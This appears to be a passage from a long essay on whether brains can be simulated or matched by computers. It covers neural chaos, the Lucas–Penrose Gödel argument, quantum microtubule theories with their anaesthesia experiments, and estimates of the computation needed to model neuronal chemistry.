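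Both results can be true. A fluctuating input current keeps correcting the cell's small timing errors. In a living network, however, an extra spike changes the input that other cells receive. Mainen and Sejnowski's experiment couldn't reveal this effect because they supplied the input themselves and deliberately excluded the unreliability of synapses.

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2018), in *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability*, studied noise and chaos in a detailed computer model of a small piece of cortex. They started several runs from identical conditions and switched different sources of noise on and off. Any noise made the voltages diverge, and so did a disturbance too weak to cause a spike. But when the model received input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, its spike timing was reliable despite the chaos, though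 synaptic noise still caused some variation. A fuller study, *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, reports millisecond precision under these conditions.

A model can't establish how reliable real cortex is, but recordings from mice also suggest that it can respond reliably. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from neurons while mice felt objects with their whiskers. More than 70 percent of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as mathematically possible. However, these neurons are at an early stage of cortical processing, and activity further from the senses may be less predictable.

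### Predicting a brain and matching its abilities

If all cortical activity is chaotic, AI Impacts says, even a copy of the brain "made as accurately as is physically possible" would diverge from the original. This makes it hard to predict a particular person, but the problem isn't specific to digital computers, because a second living brain assembled atom by atom would diverge too.

Even the same brain would diverge from its first run if someone could return it to an earlier state and run it again. The noise in its ion channels and synapses would be different the second time, and the differences would grow. A doctor reading an X-ray might look at the ribs first in one run and the lungs first in the other, and write two different reports, but she would be a competent doctor in both.

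Divergence therefore prevents a computer from reproducing one person's exact future (a token), but AGI requires only a future of the same type, and the doctor's two runs are both of that type. Anyone who counts divergence as a failure of the simulation must explain why the doctor's second run, which also diverges, isn't a failure too.

Weather and climate models differ in a similar way. According to AI Impacts, a weather forecast for more than about ten days ahead is worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. Climate models simulate the same chaotic atmosphere for decades. No simulated day matches the real weather on that date, but the models can still give realistic seasonal temperatures and numbers of storms.

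The multiply-by-ten rule shows how a program can lose track of a chaotic system and still get its statistics right. A program that stores 16 digits reaches zero after 16 steps and stays there, unlike the real system. If it adds a random digit at the end after every step, it can run forever. It will produce the wrong digits, but each digit from 0 to 9 will appear about as often as it does from a typical starting number. The random channel openings in some neuron models serve the same purpose.

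Heninger and Johnson accept that this works for relatively simple kinds of chaos. But they object that the statistics of a more complicated system may themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system starts. AI Impacts doubts that anyone could then work out the range of a brain's possible behaviour and pick a human-like example from it.

But nobody has to work out that range in advance to run a simulation. The simulation applies the rules for each neuron, and if those rules make a brain's statistics shift, they should make the simulation's shift too. People also change unpredictably between alert and distracted, or calm and anxious, without losing their general intelligence. The simulation's rules only have to be accurate enough to keep these changes within the human range.

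It is harder to tell whether a model of a manageable size can be that accurate. Chaos doesn't settle the question, because large-scale behaviour can be simple even when the small-scale details are chaotic. In a gas, which AI Impacts uses as an example, collisions between molecules amplify tiny differences extremely fast, yet engineers can describe the gas by its temperature and pressure. If the details inside neurons don't average out in this way, emulation might be intractable, but it would still be computable.

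The claim that chaos keeps a superintelligence from being much more capable than people has a similar weakness. According to the post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, simplified arguments of this kind would also rule out human planners. Brains are intelligent in a chaotic world, and perhaps with chaotic neurons, so chaos alone can't stop a machine from being intelligent.

### What would rescue the objection

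An ability that people can rely on can't depend on details finer than the brain's own variation from one occasion to the next. The objection from chaos would be much stronger if some human ability did. Suppose a mathematician could find a proof only if one particular ion channel opened within a certain microsecond. A simulation that got the channel's average behaviour right would usually miss that microsecond, but so would the mathematician's own brain, because the channel opens at random.

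Intelligence could depend on some variation in brain activity. AI Impacts suggests that brains might use chaos to generate random numbers, which would help when being unpredictable is useful, such as when an animal is escaping a predator. A computer can generate numbers for this purpose too. The AI Impacts page also mentions fast responses to unfamiliar circumstances and, more speculatively, creativity, but it doesn't identify a process that a program couldn't carry out.

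The page's most specific example is memory for smells. In rabbits, activity in the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smell, appears chaotic until the animal smells something it has learned to recognise. The activity then settles into a regular rhythm that is different for each smell. If this is right, chaos may help the rabbit switch quickly between memories. But the rhythm has to return each time the rabbit smells the same thing, so it can't depend on details that differ every time. Computers can also simulate chaos. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations have chaotic solutions under some conditions.

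The presence of chaos in the brain also does not show that evolution selected for it. Chaos may be a side effect of connecting many sensitive cells in loops, and evolution may have had no easy way to remove it.

Small events in the brain can affect behaviour. Vasquez and colleagues describe experiments in which rats learned to report 10 to 15 extra spikes in a single cortical neuron, though slowly and unreliably. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites an experiment in which stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex moved a whisker. But a burst of 10 to 15 spikes is a large event for a cell that normally fires at most a few times per second, and any simulation at the level of spikes would include it.

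A better test would replace the fine details of neural activity with random variation of the same size and statistics. If an animal, or a sufficiently accurate model of one, then did worse at some task, the details themselves would matter. None of the experiments AI Impacts collects does this.

Ordinary randomness would also be an inadequate substitute for quantum effects if brains used them in some organised way. Chaos could then amplify those effects until they changed what a person does. AI Impacts considers this possible, and says a classical computer might be unable to replicate abilities that depended on it. But chaos would amplify thermal noise just as readily, so evidence of chaos isn't evidence that the brain uses quantum effects.

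## Gödel's theorem and quantum processes in neurons

J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue from Gödel's theorem that mathematicians can recognise certain truths that a program can't. The objections from continuous values and chaos don't identify any such difference between people and programs. Penrose also proposes a structure inside neurons where the ability to recognise these truths might arise. Experiments on neurons bear on this physical proposal but not on the logical argument.

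### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a program can check any proof and, given unlimited time, list every theorem. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor disproved. (Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency, and the logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

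Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For a system F, he constructed a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove G(F)". If F proved G(F), it would also prove the statement "F proves G(F)", because checking a proof is a finite calculation that F can reproduce. But that statement is the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G(F), and G(F) is true because that is what it states.

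### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In its simplest form it runs as follows:

1. Suppose a program could establish exactly the arithmetical truths that human mathematicians can. Its results are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. Mathematicians can know that F is consistent.
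3. Mathematicians can follow Gödel's proof, so they know that if F is consistent, G(F) is true. They can therefore establish G(F).
4. F cannot prove G(F).
5. Mathematicians can therefore establish something that the program can't, which contradicts the supposition.

A machine can do everything in step 3. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar used a theorem-proving program to verify a proof of Gödel's theorem. This counts against the claim in *The non-algorithmic side of the mind* (2012) that nobody can give a machine a metalanguage, a language for talking about a system from outside. Even F can prove the conditional statement "if F is consistent, then G(F)", but if F is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

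The argument therefore depends on step 2. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that a person who can't show F to be consistent is in the same position as the machine, since both can prove the conditional but can't go on to prove its conclusion. Putnam was responding to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Gödel had criticised that version too, according to the survey *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019).

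Mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but F would have to match everything they could ever establish. If someone derived F from a model of a brain, F might take trillions of numbers to describe, and no one could tell by reading the description whether F was consistent. Experts have misjudged much shorter systems. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church published a system of logic that his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser proved inconsistent in 1935.

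Penrose often states the argument in terms of programs that never stop, such as a search for an odd number that is the sum of even numbers. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) summarises this version. Let A be a program that combines every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. If A is sound, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer, one can use the trick from the proof about the halting problem to construct a computation that never stops, although A can't show this. Anyone who knows that A is sound can see that this computation never stops. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not rely on an algorithm they could know to be sound, and in 1996 he remarked that none of his commentators had disputed this.

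They had little reason to, because the conclusion is compatible with a brain that runs a sound algorithm its owner can't know is sound, or an algorithm that sometimes makes mistakes. Gödel himself allowed for the first possibility. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) recounts that he considered whether the mind might be equivalent to a finite machine that can't fully understand its own functioning. He thought his theorem established only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical questions that no human could ever settle.

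### Penrose's answers to his critics

Turing suggested that the argument fails if human mathematicians are inconsistent. Lucas and Penrose reply that people correct their mistakes, and that what matters is what mathematicians would accept after careful checking. This is a fair description of mathematics, but correcting errors doesn't guarantee that none would remain.

Penrose also finds it implausible that natural selection produced an algorithm for advanced mathematics that mathematicians can't recognise as sound, since proving theorems didn't help our ancestors survive. He suggests that evolution instead favoured a general ability to understand. But evolution could equally have favoured general reasoning that runs on an algorithm, with theorem-proving as a by-product.

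In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tried to avoid assuming that anyone can inspect a formal system F and see that it is consistent. He supposes that I am F. Because I trust my own methods, I trust F, and I also trust F′, which is F with "I am F" added as an axiom. I therefore accept G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′. But if I am F, everything I can deduce from that assumption is a theorem of F′, and F′ can't prove G(F′). He concludes that I am not F. The 2019 survey calls this the most sophisticated and promising version of the argument, and notes that critics disagree about where such arguments go wrong.

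David Chalmers argued in 1995 that the contradiction comes from the belief that one's own methods are sound, and showed that this belief leads to a contradiction even for a reasoner that isn't a machine. Penrose answered that he needs only a restricted version of the belief, about statements that some computation never stops. The logician Solomon Feferman found technical errors in Penrose's treatment of formal systems, which Penrose considered repairable. Feferman agreed that mathematicians don't find proofs by mechanical search, but pointed out that a single formal system could still contain all the theorems they can prove.

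The philosopher Peter Koellner wrote down exact axioms for truth and for what an ideal mathematician can know. From these axioms one can prove Gödel's disjunction but neither half of it, and Penrose's new argument fails under them. An ideal mathematician with unlimited time is also a questionable stand-in for a person, who proves only finitely many theorems. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) includes a warning that idealising a human may introduce non-computability.

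### Two recent versions

Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of human intelligence*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without Gödel's theorem. An experimenter puts a person in a sealed room with a fast computer and supplies the full specification of a Turing machine that supposedly predicts what the person and computer will do together. The person must run a computation that matches the prediction and then print an integer. They go free if the integer proves the prediction wrong. The person chooses to run the part of the program that represents their own final decision, then prints a different integer, such as 8 if the computation gives 7.

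The computation might never finish, so Savelyev also uses the computer's speed. Suppose the computer runs ten billion times faster than the person thinks. If there is no result after one second, the program predicts that the person will need more than ten billion seconds, or over 300 years, to decide. The person can then refute this prediction by answering immediately.

Savelyev's theorem is that such a person can't be both computable and sound, which here means never choosing the wrong computation. He defends soundness by appealing to conscious experience and to the trust we place in mathematics. But a computable person in that room would have chosen the wrong computation. It was supposed to give their answer, but it gave 7 and they printed 8. This is the old dispute over whether people can know that their own reasoning is sound. Savelyev also accepts that for any given experimenter and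 any limited period, some Turing machine might pass for human. That is close to what AGI requires, and he writes that nothing in his paper contradicts it.

In *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, Kirkpatrick (2026) argues that computability theory captures how mathematicians calculate but leaves out much of their other work, such as inventing new logical systems. The main example is Kruskal's tree theorem, which implies that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree fits inside a later one. Mathematicians have proved it, but Kirkpatrick claims that artificial computers never can, because they use second-order arithmetic, a logic too weak to prove the theorem.

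A computer's circuits don't determine which axioms its programs use, however. A program can work from the axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove Kruskal's theorem. Kirkpatrick grants that a computer can check proofs in set theory. It can therefore also find them, by generating every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one. This would be hopelessly slow, but it shows that the task is computable. The claim about second-order arithmetic is also wrong. The logician Harvey Friedman showed that certain weaker parts of it can't prove Kruskal's theorem, but the full system can.

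Kirkpatrick adds that people can decide more reliably than software whether a program will halt. The halting theorem rules out a program that always answers this correctly, but people can't always answer it correctly either. For example, a simple program could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. No mathematician knows whether it would ever stop.

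Kirkpatrick also cites Feferman's 1962 proof that one of Turing's methods for adding new axioms indefinitely still misses some truths. In the same paper, Feferman proved that a stronger method reaches every truth of arithmetic if someone chooses the right path through the extensions. No program can make that choice in general, and there is no evidence that people can. Rapaport observes that no argument for uncomputable cognition is as generally accepted as the proof about the halting problem.

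### Why Penrose needs new physics

If people have an uncomputable ability, something in the brain has to produce it. Ordinary quantum mechanics can't, because a program can simulate it. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of several states. The weights change according to Schrödinger's equation until a measurement gives one of the states at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. For the forces that act in molecules, a program can approximate the equation's solution as closely as one likes, calculate the probabilities, and choose an outcome with a random number.

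Simulating a quantum system on a digital computer can take an impractical amount of memory or time. A system with n parts, each with two possible states, can require 2ⁿ weights. Storing them takes about 17 gigabytes for 30 parts and about 18 million gigabytes for 50, and for 300 parts there are more weights than atoms in the observable universe. A program can save memory by calculating the contributions one at a time, but the number of steps still grows exponentially. Nobody has proved that a more efficient method is impossible. So if the brain were a large quantum computer, copying it on digital hardware might be intractable, but its behavior would still be computable.

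The same applies to the physicist Matthew Fisher's proposal that the spins of phosphorus nuclei carry quantum information between neurons, since these spins would obey ordinary quantum mechanics. The experimental support is also mixed. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) cites a test in mice in which two calcium isotopes had the same effect on anaesthesia, although only one of them has nuclear spin. If nuclear spins mattered in the way Fisher proposes, the isotopes should have had different effects.

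Penrose accepts that the known laws of physics are computable but thinks they are incomplete. He proposes that gravity makes superpositions collapse by themselves, a process he calls objective reduction, and that no algorithm can calculate the result.

The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that support a cell's shape and serve as tracks for transport inside it. The theory he developed with Roger Penrose, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), is mainly a theory of consciousness. It bears on computability only if superpositions last long enough in microtubules, their collapse affects when neurons spike, and the collapse follows an uncomputable law.

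### How long superpositions could last

A superposition in a warm, wet cell constantly interacts with the surrounding molecules. These interactions destroy the coherence between its parts, a process called decoherence, and the superposition then behaves like an ordinary random mixture. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that decoherence would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule. A spike lasts about ten billion times longer. For a neuron in a superposition of spiking and not spiking, he calculated 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

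Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition. He had assumed its parts were tens of nanometres apart, whereas Orch OR needs a separation about the size of an atomic nucleus. With this and other corrections, they calculated that coherence would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also argued that ordered water around the microtubules could extend this to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. According to *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems* (2010), critics have also pointed out that Tegmark's formula makes coherence last longer as the temperature rises, contrary to what physicists observe.

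These are good reasons to distrust Tegmark's exact figure, but they don't show that the longer times are correct. Those times are also calculated, and they depend on assumptions about proteins and water in living cells. The estimates differ by a factor of a hundred million to a trillion.

Defenders of Orch OR have also reduced the time a superposition must last. In the theory, a superposition collapses after a time t = ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy associated with separating the superposed masses. Hameroff and Penrose first chose 25 milliseconds, to match brain rhythms of 40 cycles per second. According to Ma and Wang, this requires a superposition of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, the proteins that form microtubules. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose adopted 10⁻⁷ seconds, which is easier to defend against decoherence but requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or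 50,000 times as many. To connect ten million collapses per second to thoughts that take a few tenths of a second, they proposed that fast vibrations with slightly different frequencies produce slow beats.

Experimenters have reported that microtubules vibrate millions of times per second, but the vibrations may be classical, according to the review *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019). Experiments with ultraviolet light provide stronger evidence of quantum behaviour. In 2023 researchers measured how far the energy of absorbed light travels between molecules of the amino acid tryptophan in purified microtubules. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the distance as 6.6 nanometres, which is less than the length of one tubulin unit. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced it to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively. In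 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported superradiance, in which many molecules emit light cooperatively. The fluorescence became more efficient as tubulin assembled into larger structures, even at room temperature.

Both experiments used microtubules outside the brain and excited their electrons with light. Penrose's collapse requires a superposition of displaced masses, and neither experiment tested for one. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* calls for direct measurements of coherence in microtubules and for a test of whether anaesthetics weaken the superradiance in proportion to the dose.

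### Microtubules and anaesthesia

Hameroff and Penrose propose that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum states in microtubules. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested whether epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, would make rats harder to anaesthetise. They repeatedly exposed eight male rats to 4 percent isoflurane and timed how long each took to stop righting itself when placed on its back. After an injection of the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds). Seven of the eight took longer, and the people timing them didn't know when the rats had received the drug.

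The main weakness is that every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have become tolerant to isoflurane. Four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds, over about 70 days. Khan and colleagues estimate that tolerance could explain at most 40 seconds of the delay in the main group, which they tested over a shorter period. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the delay fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, and 40 seconds of tolerance could account for nearly all of that.

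A 2025 experiment, *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, had separate control groups of 12 mice that received saline. The researchers raised the concentration of isoflurane in steps and estimated the level at which half the mice lost the righting reflex:

| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane level with drug | Level with saline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | stabilises | 0.75% | 0.97% |
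| Paclitaxel | stabilises | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | destabilises | 0.74% | 0.98% |

Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat experiment, made the mice easier to anaesthetise. The mice received it daily for two weeks, while most of the rats had one injection. Still, the two stabilising drugs had opposite effects within the same study. *Conscious active inference II*, a paper from the laboratory behind the rat experiment, nevertheless says that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that such drugs interact with isoflurane. The mouse study found an interaction, but not the delay that the theory predicts.

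In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) treats the anaesthesia results as support for a quantum theory. But Khan and colleagues, whose senior researcher was Wiest, acknowledge a classical explanation, in which anaesthetics weaken the signals between neurons by disrupting transport along microtubules.

The most direct evidence that microtubules affect spikes comes from Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which reported that driving microtubules at their resonant frequencies changed the firing of cultured neurons. Ma and Wang say other laboratories still have to establish how reproducible this is in an intact brain. If the effect is confirmed, modellers may have to add microtubule vibrations to their equations, but these vibrations are also computable.

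### The missing law of collapse

The formula t = ħ/E predicts when a superposition should collapse, but not which state results. Penrose has not supplied a law that determines the state, only the requirement that such a law be uncomputable. The physicist Lajos Diósi proposed a similar gravitational collapse with a random result, which a program with a random number generator can simulate.

Diósi's model also predicts that collapsing matter emits radiation, as *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) notes. In 2020 physicists using a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported finding too little of this radiation for the simplest version of the model to be right. Penrose's own proposal doesn't include the radiation, so this result doesn't rule it out. But even if an experiment detected gravitational collapse, physicists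 would still need evidence that the outcomes follow an uncomputable rule. Neuroscientists would also have to explain how those outcomes help a mathematician recognise that a formal system is consistent, which the rodent experiments can't show because they recorded only when an animal stopped turning itself over.

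## Chemistry inside and around neurons, and the cost of computing it

Neurons also depend on a lot of ordinary chemistry, and some critics of AGI have based an objection on it that doesn't require new physics. Chemicals drift between brain cells, and proteins inside each neuron react with one another and switch genes on and off. A model that contains only voltages and spikes omits this chemistry, and including it may require more computation than any computer could perform.

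In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that a single neuron is probably more complex than an entire convolutional network for recognising images. He pointed out that a human cell contains about 10 billion proteins, and that a chemical arriving at a synapse can start a chain of protein reactions that ends with a gene producing a new protein. He found it strange that so many researchers hoped to replicate the brain's behaviour from electrical signals alone.

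The replication argument allows for chemistry, since its premises cover neurons, the brain's other cells and the chemicals between them. But its defenders still need to know which chemical processes affect what a brain can do, and how much computation it takes to simulate them.

### Signals other than spikes

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how groups of neurons respond. They include dopamine and many neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids that neurons release into the space between cells. Neuromodulators spread by diffusion and mostly act by starting reactions inside the receiving cell, so their effects take from hundreds of milliseconds to minutes. They matter for behaviour. Mice engineered to lack dopamine stop eating and starve within weeks unless they receive a drug that the body turns into dopamine. People who lose the neurons that make the neuropeptide orexin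 develop narcolepsy.

However, these signals are slow and fairly rare. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, cites an estimate that a nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of neuropeptide.

Glial cells are about as numerous as neurons, though textbooks long gave a mistaken ratio of ten to one. The strongest evidence that they process information concerns astrocytes, star-shaped cells that wrap around synapses. When neurons near an astrocyte are active, its calcium level rises, sometimes within about 120 milliseconds but often over several seconds, and it can then release chemicals that affect the neurons. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues put zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming didn't move them forward. As the fish kept failing, calcium built up in their astrocytes,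 and eventually the fish gave up. When the researchers disabled the astrocytes, the fish were less likely to give up. Carlsmith notes, however, that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, which would be surprising if glia did most of the brain's information processing.

Gap junctions are channels that connect two neurons directly, so current passes between them in a fraction of a millisecond. Mice that lack the main protein in these channels have trouble learning precisely timed movements. A program can calculate this current the same way it calculates current between two compartments of a dendrite. But it has to do so at every time step, whereas it needs to update an ordinary synapse only when a spike arrives. If each step is one millisecond and each synapse receives one spike per second, a gap junction needs about a thousand times as many updates as a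 synapse. Gap junctions could therefore account for most of the computation unless they are at least a thousand times rarer than synapses.

Neurons also influence one another through electric fields. In 2019 Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues showed that a slow wave of activity could cross a complete cut through a piece of hippocampus, and that cancelling the electric field stopped it. The fields usually change a cell's voltage by less than 0.5 mV, while a resting neuron needs a rise of about 15 mV to fire. In fruit flies, neighbouring smell neurons inhibit each other through a shared field, and this appears to change how the flies respond to odours. Neuroscientists have no comparable evidence for mammals, and Carlsmith considers the role of these fields in the healthy brain an open question.

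Activity can also switch genes on within minutes, and the resulting proteins may change a neuron for days. In the 1960s the biochemist Bernard Agranoff trained goldfish to avoid an electric shock and then injected a drug that stops cells from making proteins. Fish injected immediately after training remembered little a few days later, but fish injected an hour after training remembered normally. This suggests that lasting memories require new proteins. A model of a brain that learns has to include this effect, but simulating it could take fairly little computation because the process is slow. Updating all of the roughly 20,000 genes in each of 86 billion neurons once per second would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ updates per second, and a realistic model would need far fewer.

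Some researchers think that molecules inside neurons also store memories directly. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson and colleagues studied Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum, in ferrets. They repeatedly stimulated two of a cell's inputs a fixed time apart, and the cell learned to pause its firing at about the right moment, for different intervals of a few tenths of a second. Because they stimulated the incoming fibres directly, the timing probably didn't come from the rest of the network. Such pauses help an animal blink at the right time. If the timing is stored inside the cell, a model that represents memory only by the strength of synapses would leave it out, and programmers would need to know about the cell's timer before they could add one to the model.

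### How a program calculates chemical reactions

Reaction–diffusion equations describe how substances spread and react. For one substance in a thin dendrite, the equation is:

∂c/∂t = D · ∂²c/∂x² + R(c)

Here c is the concentration at position x and time t, and D is the diffusion coefficient. The term with D represents diffusion of the substance from higher to lower concentration. R(c) is the rate at which reactions produce the substance minus the rate at which they remove it. As with Rall's cable equation, a program divides the dendrite into short pieces and advances time in small steps.

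Suppose each piece is 1 micrometre long, the diffusion coefficient D is 100 square micrometres per second, and each step lasts 1 millisecond. One piece has a concentration of 2 micromolar, and its neighbours have concentrations of 3 and 2 micromolar. In one step, diffusion adds 100 × 0.001 × (3 − 2) = 0.1 micromolar from the first neighbour and nothing from the second. If an enzyme removes the substance at a rate of 10 per second, it takes away 10 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.02 micromolar. The new concentration is 2.08 micromolar.

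Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance. With the same value of D, a molecule typically takes about 2 microseconds to cross the 20-nanometre gap at a synapse, but about 50 seconds to diffuse 100 micrometres. A program can therefore often use longer time steps for chemicals that act over long distances.

Average concentrations are misleading when there are only a few molecules. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, small bulges with a volume of perhaps 0.1 cubic micrometres. At a typical resting concentration, a spine that size contains about six free calcium ions, and chance determines whether one of them meets a particular protein. In 1976 the physicist Daniel Gillespie published an algorithm that simulates such reactions one at a time. If the molecules are well mixed, it produces each possible sequence of reactions with exactly the right probability.

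For example, suppose a spine contains 5 free enzyme molecules, 20 free messenger molecules, and 3 bound pairs made of one of each. Any free enzyme can bind any free messenger, at a rate of 0.1 per second for each possible pair. Each bound pair splits at a rate of 2 per second. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It calculates the total rate of each reaction. Binding happens at 0.1 × 5 × 20 = 10 per second and splitting at 2 × 3 = 6 per second, so the next reaction of either kind arrives at a rate of 16 per second.
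2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.45, and converts it into a waiting time of −ln(0.45)/16, or about 0.05 seconds.
3. It draws another random number to choose the reaction. Binding has a probability of 10/16, or 0.625. If the number is 0.70, which is above 0.625, a pair splits.
4. There are now 6 free enzymes, 21 free messengers and 2 bound pairs. The rates become 12.6 and 4 per second, and the algorithm starts again.

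Every step of this procedure is computable, but the amount of computation can be enormous. Researchers usually measure it in floating-point operations per second, each operation being one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Carlsmith lists rough estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom for simulating a whole brain in real time. A network of spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ operations per second, a model that includes the cells' metabolism 10²⁵, and one that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules 10⁴³. No foreseeable computer could run the molecular model. Most participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop expected the necessary level of detail to be somewhere between the first two, though people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a neutral sample.

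The simulation also needs the starting amount of each molecule and the rate of each reaction, and biologists have measured only a small share of these in living neurons. The objection from chemistry is therefore about missing data and the amount of computation required.

### Where the figure of 10²¹ comes from

The best-known attempt to turn the objection into a number is Dettmers's. He estimated that the brain performs 1.075 × 10²¹ operations per second, and concluded that a technological singularity, in which AI overtakes human intelligence, was unlikely this century. His figure is the product of these factors:

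| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Times per second that each neuron processes its input | 200 |
| Synapses per neuron | 10,000 |
| Recent time steps counted for each synapse | 5 |
| Branches per dendrite | 5 |
| Dendrites per neuron | 50 |
| Recent time steps counted for each branch | 5 |

The first two factors multiply to 1.72 × 10¹³. The synapses and their time steps multiply this by 50,000, and the dendrites, branches and their time steps by another 1,250. Dettmers includes the dendrites because they can produce their own spikes, and he models them as a filter that combines signals from different branches and times.

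He calls the result a lower bound because it omits many processes, including glia, electrical synapses, protein signalling and gene regulation. He reached the figure of 10²¹ by choosing to multiply the numbers for synapses and dendrites together, so it includes almost none of the chemistry he describes.

Several of the factors are doubtful. Dettmers gives an average firing rate of 200 spikes per second, whereas Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, partly because of an estimate that cortical neurons averaging even 1.8 spikes per second would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Dettmers's time steps are also inconsistent. He gets five by dividing the 80 to 200 milliseconds it takes to recognise an object into video frames at 30 per second, but uses 200 steps per second elsewhere in the calculation. Making the two agree could raise or lower the total.

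The result also depends heavily on Purkinje cells, which are all in the cerebellum and make up about a thousandth of the brain's neurons. Dettmers estimates that there are about 100 million of them, each with about 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites, and he assumes ten branches per dendrite. With these numbers, the same formula gives 5 × 10²⁰, almost half of his total. Carlsmith mentions reports that some people born without a cerebellum have only mildly reduced intelligence, although others have severe impairments and researchers dispute some of the milder cases.

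### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replied to Dettmers in 2021. He mainly objected that the formula pairs every synapse with every dendritic branch of the same neuron, though most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A program could first add up what happens on each branch and then combine the branches. The number of operations would then depend on the number of synapses plus the number of branches, instead of the product of the two. With Dettmers's figures of 10,000 synapses and 250 branches per neuron, the product is 2.5 million and the sum is 10,250, which is about 240 times smaller.

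Byrnes also objects to the two factors of five for time, which multiply the estimated computation by 25. The formula compares each of a synapse's last five states with each of a branch's last five states. A simulation can instead store the neuron's current state and update it at each step, as programs do with the gates in the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Most synapses also receive no spike in a typical time step, which reduces the computation by roughly another factor of ten. Byrnes concludes that the estimate is about 50,000 times too high.

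Dividing 10²¹ by 50,000 gives about 2 × 10¹⁶, but Byrnes warns readers not to treat this as his own estimate of the computation a brain simulation would need. He was only trying to show that the argument for 10²¹ fails. In December 2025 he added a note that he no longer endorses many details in the opening section of his reply, which he wrote when he was new to neuroscience, but that he is more confident than ever in the part about the 10²¹ figure.

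His answer about the chemistry that Dettmers left out is less precise. He thinks that a neuron's useful function is much simpler than the neuron itself, so engineers could build a brain-like AI without reproducing most of the biology. For example, he mentions a proposal that dendritic spikes in the cortex work roughly like a set of simple ANDs and ORs, though he thinks they may do other things too. He admits that this is intuition rather than a rigorous argument.

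Some evidence supports his view. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to imitate a cortical neuron, and Carlsmith estimates that scaling it up to the whole brain would take about 10²¹ operations per second. The ELM neuron imitates the same cell with under ten thousand parameters. If it used each parameter once per millisecond, simulating 10¹¹ neurons would take only about 10¹⁸ operations per second.

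If a single number represents the strength of a synapse, new learning easily overwrites old memories. In 2016 Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a synapse with several interacting variables, some fast and some slow, which loosely resemble the chains of reactions in a real synapse. Christos Kaplanis and colleagues then gave artificial learning systems synapses of this kind, and the systems forgot less. Carlsmith reports that adding 30 variables to each synapse made the program take only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. Some of the chemistry in synapses may therefore be important for intelligence but take little computation to imitate.

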